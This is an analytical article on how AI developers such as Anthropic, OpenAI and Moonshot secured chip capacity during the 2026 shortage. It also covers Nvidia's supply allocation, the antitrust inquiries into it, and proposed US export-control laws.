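Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes many thousands of connected chips, so spare chips rented by the month are of little use. Developers have to order chips long before they know how many they will need. Anthropic tells investors that it buys capacity 12–18 months ahead. So it probably ordered much of the capacity it used in mid-2026 during the first half of 2025, when its half-year revenue was only $1.2 billion.

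### Anthropic's shortage and its suppliers

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was fourteen times that of a year earlier, but its spending on computing was less than four times as high. Tom's Hardware calculates from the company's share prospectus that at least $5.9 billion of the $8.9 billion it spent went on training, research and internal use. Serving customers took $2.4 billion. Anthropic runs all its computing as one shared pool, so both kinds of work compete for the same machines. The company has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", according to the prospectus. When it ran short, it bought short-term capacity at a higher price per unit.

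When Anthropic announced its first deal with SpaceX, it raised the limits on how much customers could use its AI model, Claude. This suggests that the chip shortage had kept those limits low. In May, the research firm IDC (2026) wrote that Anthropic had less committed capacity than its rival OpenAI.

Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments then rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion by the end of June, and it has since added about $245 billion, including leases. The table lists its large known suppliers. Each yearly figure is the contract's value divided by its term in years, except for SpaceX's, which is the yearly rate once all the capacity is running.

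| Supplier | Chips | Size, $ billion | Length | Per year, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs | 161.2 in rent | Five-year leases | 32 |
| Google | Google TPUs | At least 114.5 | April 2026–July 2033 | 16 |
| Google and other TPU providers | Google TPUs | 125–150 | Delivery 2028–2031 | Unknown |
| SpaceX | Nvidia | Up to 120.5 | Into 2029 | 37 |
| Amazon | Amazon's Trainium and others | At least 110 | May 2026–April 2036 | 11 |
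| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least 44.9 | November 2026–May 2033 | 7 |
| Nscale | Nvidia | Up to 44.6 | Into 2033 | 7 |
| Lambda | Nvidia | About 41.3 | Into 2034 | Unknown |
| AMD | AMD | More than 20 | From 2027 | Unknown |
| Volta (reported) | Nvidia | 10 | Six years | 2 |
| CoreWeave (reported) | Nvidia | 6.8 | Several years | Unknown |

All but the last two rows come from the prospectus. Cape Fear Advisors traced the CoreWeave deal to a press release but did not find it in any of CoreWeave's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

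These sums can't be added together to get a total debt, because some are minimums, some are maximums and one is an estimate. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that Anthropic blacked out its own total in the public filing of October 26. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that an earlier, confidential draft gave a total of at least $518 billion with six partners, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Between the draft and the public version, the SpaceX maximum rose from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion and Microsoft's minimum from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion. Anthropic was evidently still short of chips in the autumn. By late November it was reportedly giving up some older SpaceX chips, so the shortage no longer extended to every chip model.

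More than half of the spending in the prospectus is for TPUs, and about a third is for Nvidia's chips. Nscale and Lambda, the two GPU clouds in the prospectus, account for 11%. Nvidia's choice of which GPU clouds to supply therefore affects a fairly small part of Anthropic's long-term plans.

Anthropic will pay SpaceX, which trains competing models, $37 billion a year, more than a third of its yearly payments to its five largest suppliers. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the contracts' initial periods end in January and March 2027. Elon Musk could therefore take back the largest single piece of Anthropic's capacity within months, although he would give up that income.

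Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic and resell its models, but they also compete with it. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's sales went through their clouds, which kept about 16 cents of each dollar, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Anthropic warns in its IPO prospectus that such conflicts of interest could "adversely affect our access to compute". The cloud companies can also see Anthropic's prices and terms, which might influence how much capacity they give it. Amazon also provides a credit facility, which becomes available in stages as Amazon delivers computing capacity.

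Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases the computing equipment itself, while partners supply the land and power and run the data centre, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. This removes the GPU cloud or hyperscaler as an intermediary, but the developer must be able to sign leases for equipment worth tens of billions of dollars.

### OpenAI's larger sites

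OpenAI began planning dedicated data centres on this scale earlier. It expects to share the costs of Stargate, its $500 billion plan, with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX. Its contracts are harder to compare with Anthropic's because OpenAI has not published a prospectus.

Power is a rough way to compare Anthropic's and OpenAI's capacity. Anthropic had long-term contracts for 3.5 gigawatts of dedicated capacity by early 2026, according to Business Standard. Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus covers 4.25 gigawatts, but none of that will run before 2028. The Business Times reported in August that the whole Ohio hub could reach 10 gigawatts and that OpenAI was also planning a data centre in Georgia that might cost more than $30 billion. OpenAI may end up with more capacity of its own, but it needs Nvidia's credit to get the Ohio lease, just as Anthropic needed Broadcom's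 and Google's credit to finance its TPUs and the buildings for them.

OpenAI also orders enough chips to influence what chip makers offer. Mint reports that in 2025 OpenAI's engineers found that Nvidia's chips ran Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, too slowly. OpenAI prepared to sign with Cerebras, which makes faster chips for some of this work. That December Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion to license the technology of Groq, a start-up with a similar product, and to hire its leaders. OpenAI was set to be among the first customers for the resulting Nvidia chip. Other customers' demands may have contributed to Nvidia's decision, but few developers could prompt a response of that size.

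### Moonshot and its investor's chips

Moonshot, the Chinese start-up that makes the Kimi models, has far fewer choices. It reportedly uses about 20,000 of Nvidia's older Hopper chips through an agreement with Alibaba, one of its largest investors. These chips provide a key part of the computing power behind Kimi. According to Rooprai's Reuters report on a Bloomberg article, Alibaba expects the companies it invests in to use its cloud.

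Alibaba called the alleged supply of H200 chips to Moonshot "completely groundless". The denial covers only the H200, which is one of several Hopper models. Reuters could not confirm the report.

Renting 20,000 H100 chips for a year would cost about $480 million, based on the price of about $2.72 an hour per chip that SemiAnalysis's October figures imply for a one-year rental. Anthropic was spending at least 25 times as much on training, research and internal use. The gap is probably smaller than this suggests, because Moonshot can also use Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia. Even so, Moonshot said in July that its Kimi K3 model approached the performance of Anthropic's Fable.

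Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, said Moonshot had distilled Fable 5, meaning that it trained Kimi on the stronger model's answers. If he is right, Moonshot saved computing power by using the results of Anthropic's spending, and Kimi is weaker evidence that a developer can compete with a small allocation. A developer can't take the lead through distillation, because it needs a better model to learn from.

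Alibaba is Moonshot's investor, supplier and competitor, much as Google and Amazon are for Anthropic. Some Alibaba employees were disappointed when Moonshot's Kimi surpassed the company's own Qwen models with similar training resources. Alibaba doesn't seem to have cut Moonshot's access to computing capacity in response. It gains from Moonshot's success as a shareholder, but it could become less willing to supply Moonshot if Kimi takes customers from Qwen.

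Moonshot may soon depend more on Alibaba. Under the American rule of November 19, a foreign data centre that already has covered chips can need a licence to start using them to supply significant computing power to a Chinese company, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Moonshot had been looking for more chips to train its next model, but new capacity in Southeast Asia will be harder to get, which leaves Alibaba in a stronger position to set terms.

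### Start-ups and universities

Andreessen Horowitz, one of Volta's main investors, argues that most start-ups pay more and wait longer for computing power because lenders won't finance them. The firm says these start-ups have to raise money about every 18 months and get less flexible computing power. Volta is meant to be the new cloud for such companies.

At the GB300 prices in SemiAnalysis's worked example, a start-up renting 1,000 chips for one year would pay $59 million, while a customer with a six-year contract would pay $35 million a year, or $210 million in total. If the start-up raises $100 million at a time, the supplier can't count on being paid after the second year of a six-year contract, and no bank will lend much against it. Part of the higher one-year price also covers the supplier's risk that the chips will sit idle.

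The three-year minimums and full prepayments that some suppliers now demand are hard to meet for the same reason.

Before the shortage, GPU clouds widened access. In March 2025 Microsoft and Amazon both listed the H100 at $12.29 an hour without a commitment, according to Techzine's *Anthropic raises $3.5 billion with new funding round*. SemiAnalysis's index was $3.60 that quarter, and one-year contracts cost around $2. Large customers rarely pay list price, so small companies that could not negotiate a discount gained the most.

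In 2026, though, the new clouds sold much of their capacity to one very large customer, Anthropic. Its contracts with Nscale, Lambda and Volta are worth about $96 billion, if the reports about Volta are right. So Volta's first big customer is not the kind of company Volta's investors describe. The investors could reply that a long contract with a large developer helps Volta borrow, and that start-ups will benefit when it builds its next sites, but the published terms don't reserve any capacity for start-ups.

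A few start-ups get chips and the money to pay for them in the same deal. In 2025 Poolside negotiated with both AMD and Nvidia, and each offered its latest chips along with an investment. AMD could offer only $250 million. Nvidia offered $500 million immediately and up to $1 billion if Poolside met later fundraising targets, and Poolside chose Nvidia.

For universities, price alone rules out frontier training. A $1 million computing grant would have covered a year's rent on 31 B200 chips at SemiAnalysis's April price, and would cover 17 at the early December price. Volta is installing about 36,000 chips for a single customer. A university would need a grant thousands of times larger to train on that scale, and no change in Nvidia's queue would close that funding gap. The shortage does limit smaller academic experiments, because grants are usually fixed sums and rents have nearly doubled.

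Nvidia doesn't publish how long each kind of buyer waits, but its sales give some idea of who holds the machines. Hyperscalers bought 56% of its data-centre products in the quarter to October. This figure is a poor measure of their share of all AI computing, because they rent many of these chips to others and own large numbers of TPUs and other chips that Nvidia's figures leave out.

### Chip makers' choice or developers' credit?

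One explanation for these differences is that chip makers and intermediaries decide which developers can compete. The other is that access depends on a developer's money and creditworthiness, in which case more cloud providers and lenders would allow more developers to compete.

Anthropic's experience fits the second explanation fairly well. It plans to spend more on TPUs than on Nvidia's chips, yet several suppliers are providing it with Nvidia's newest systems, and Nvidia has agreed to invest in it. If Nvidia punished developers for using rival chips, Anthropic would be an obvious target, but Nvidia seems to be competing for its business instead. Anthropic's money could not end the shortage immediately, but it bought short-term capacity and then a place in almost every large supplier's plans.

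Firmus and Nscale are evidence for the same view. Nvidia's support did not save Firmus's share listing, and a $45 billion contract did not solve Nscale's financing problem.

But some of that creditworthiness came from chip suppliers. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced its $50 billion building plan, and that much of the borrowing came before its revenue rose sharply. Lenders were willing to lend partly because Broadcom and Google backed the payments. A chip supplier can therefore influence who competes by choosing whose debts to guarantee, even if it never refuses an order.

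Nvidia may have more direct power over Lambda's contract with Anthropic, Lambda's largest customer. Lambda or Anthropic can end $34.9 billion of the contract if Lambda doesn't secure its data centre lease in time. Nvidia, which supplies Lambda's chips, reportedly holds the main lease on the Texas site where Lambda plans to install them, so Lambda would need to get space from Nvidia to keep Anthropic as a customer.

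Smaller companies have more to fear from upsetting Nvidia. Mint reports that CoreWeave executives privately told other chip companies they were reluctant to use non-Nvidia chips for that reason. CoreWeave disputes this and says customer demand and performance determine its choices. Nvidia's investments don't explicitly require anyone to buy its products, according to Mint, but some companies depend on them so heavily that they have in effect ruled out other chips.

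Delivery records would be the best way to separate the two explanations. They could be used to compare developers that have equally good credit and finished data centres, and that order the same chips in the same month, but differ in whether they also use AMD's chips. If Nvidia regularly delivers first to those that don't use AMD's chips, its choices matter beyond money. If both groups wait equally long, and developers with weaker credit wait longer, money is the better explanation. The comparison should leave out credit that came from Nvidia, because including it would treat Nvidia's support as the developer's own financial strength.

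The end of the shortage will provide another test. Small developers should then find capacity easily if allocation held them back, but if the problem was credit, suppliers will still ask them for prepayment even with machines idle. It would also help to know what share of the new clouds' capacity goes to companies that could not have rented from a hyperscaler.

The evidence so far suggests that American developers are limited mainly by how much money and credit they can get, and that chip makers influence who gets capacity largely through the credit they provide. The main limit on Chinese developers, even those as rich as Alibaba and Tencent, is American law.

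### The competition inquiries into Nvidia

By late 2025 Nvidia had disclosed that competition regulators in the European Union, the United States, Britain, China and South Korea were asking about its GPU sales, its investments and its "efforts to allocate supply". American law generally lets even a dominant company ration supply and choose its customers, as long as it doesn't use that choice to shut out competitors.

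The US Justice Department has explored whether Nvidia unfairly offered larger allocations of AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Lawyers call this tying, which means using power over one product to sell another.

Tying is unusually powerful during a shortage. In the earlier example, a chip was worth $15,000 more to its buyer than Nvidia's price. Suppose the buyer also needs networking equipment for each chip, which Nvidia sells for $10,000 and a rival sells for $7,000, with no difference in quality. If buying from the rival means losing the chip, the buyer will pay Nvidia's extra $3,000. Even if the rival gave its equipment away, the buyer would save only $10,000 and lose the $15,000 gain from the chip. Nvidia declined to comment on the allegation.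 It could argue that chips and networks work better when one company designs both, which would justify selling them together but not necessarily giving more chips to buyers who take both.

The Justice Department is also examining Nvidia's deals with other companies. It has asked whether the $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, would give Nvidia control over a main way of distributing those models. Nvidia says Hugging Face will keep working with other companies' chips and cloud services, and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

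The legal question in the Groq case is whether Nvidia structured a takeover as a licence to avoid the government review that large acquisitions normally require. The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia’s licensing deal with Groq* says the department could fine Nvidia but would probably not undo the deal. Nvidia called the deal an example of "the American system working as designed". Groq still sells cloud services and was raising new money in August, which supports Nvidia's argument that it did not simply absorb a competitor.

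Nvidia's support for its customers could also make it harder for rival chip makers to compete. Nvidia put $17.5 billion into private companies and infrastructure funds in the year to January 2026, according to Game Industry Library's summary of its annual report. LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reported in August that Nvidia's financing of GPU clouds could lead to an antitrust suit. If guarantees reserve buildings for Nvidia's systems, as in Ohio, rivals may have too few places to install their own. Nvidia says it invests so developers and customers can innovate faster, and that customers choose its products for their performance.

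The US Justice Department's antitrust inquiry into Nvidia began under President Biden and was still open in November 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens*. The department has not sued and may never sue.

France has concentrated on software. Its competition authority searched Nvidia's offices in September 2023, and in June 2024 it warned that the industry depended too heavily on CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. The theory is that developers whose programs are written for CUDA can't easily move to another chip, so Nvidia can impose terms they would otherwise refuse. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide revenue (Assodigitale, *Nvidia verso la chiusura dell’indagine antitrust francese su GPU e software CUDA*). The inquiry was almost complete in July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia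 is nearing its end, regulator says*), but the authority had not published any charges.

Anthropic runs its models on four families of chips, which somewhat weakens the French theory. But it had to develop its own software to distribute the work among them, and a small company can't easily do that.

The EU's questions go back to at least July 2024, when its competition chief, Margrethe Vestager, described a "huge bottleneck" in Nvidia's chips and called her inquiries preliminary (Heijmans and Stolton, *There's a 'huge bottleneck' in Nvidia AI chips*, 2024). The European Union's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), a note to the OECD, repeats the concern that chip manufacturing could hold back new competitors. By early 2026 the European Commission was asking companies whether data-centre components were equivalent to similar products used elsewhere, according to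 The Capitol Forum's *EU Nvidia Scrutiny Intensifies with New Questions on Data Center Components* (2026).

Such questions help the Commission decide which products belong to the same market, which can determine whether Nvidia is dominant. cep's *Competition in GenAI Updated Assessment* puts Nvidia's share of AI GPUs at up to 92%. That figure excludes TPUs, so Nvidia's share would be smaller in a market that included every accelerator. If the Commission does find Nvidia dominant, European law gives it stronger grounds for a case than American law would, because it specifically lists unequal terms for comparable customers as a possible abuse. A formal EU case was still hypothetical in March, according to Investor.bg's *Антимонополните органи на ЕС проучват „цялата“ AI дейност на Big Tech*.

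China complains that Nvidia supplies Chinese customers with too little. In 2020 China approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese buyers on fair terms. Chinese regulators have since reached a preliminary finding against Nvidia over the weaker products it sold in China to comply with American export controls. Nvidia warned investors in February 2026 that it could face fines and restrictions. It argues that American law forbade it to sell the better chips, so it could not have satisfied both governments.

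### American buyers first

Some members of Congress want to set part of the allocation by law. Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act would have given American companies the chance to buy AI chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, backed by the White House, that kept the measure out of the 2025 defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Jensen Huang called the bill "detrimental" to the United States at the time. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate that the best chips should go to American companies. When Banks pointed out the contradiction, Huang said he did not recall the remark or know the details of the bill.

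Banks's new proposal, the AI Overwatch Act, replaces priority with a ban. It would stop Nvidia and other makers from selling chips of Blackwell quality to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' use of such chips in foreign data centres. The Senate's version of the defence bill includes it along with two other measures on chips, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). By December 4 congressional leaders had agreed to keep all three measures in the final text, but Congress had not yet passed the bill.

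The Chip Security Act, another of the three, would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But on November 30, Nvidia said it would add a requirement that GPU clouds outside the United States install Nvidia's own tracking software.

Giving American buyers priority or banning sales to China would do little for American developers who are short of chips now. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of less advanced chips in the quarter to October, about 2% of its revenue. The GAIN AI Act would have mattered more if Nvidia had been free to sell its newest chips there. Even then, putting American companies first would not have settled whether Nvidia should serve Microsoft or a start-up.
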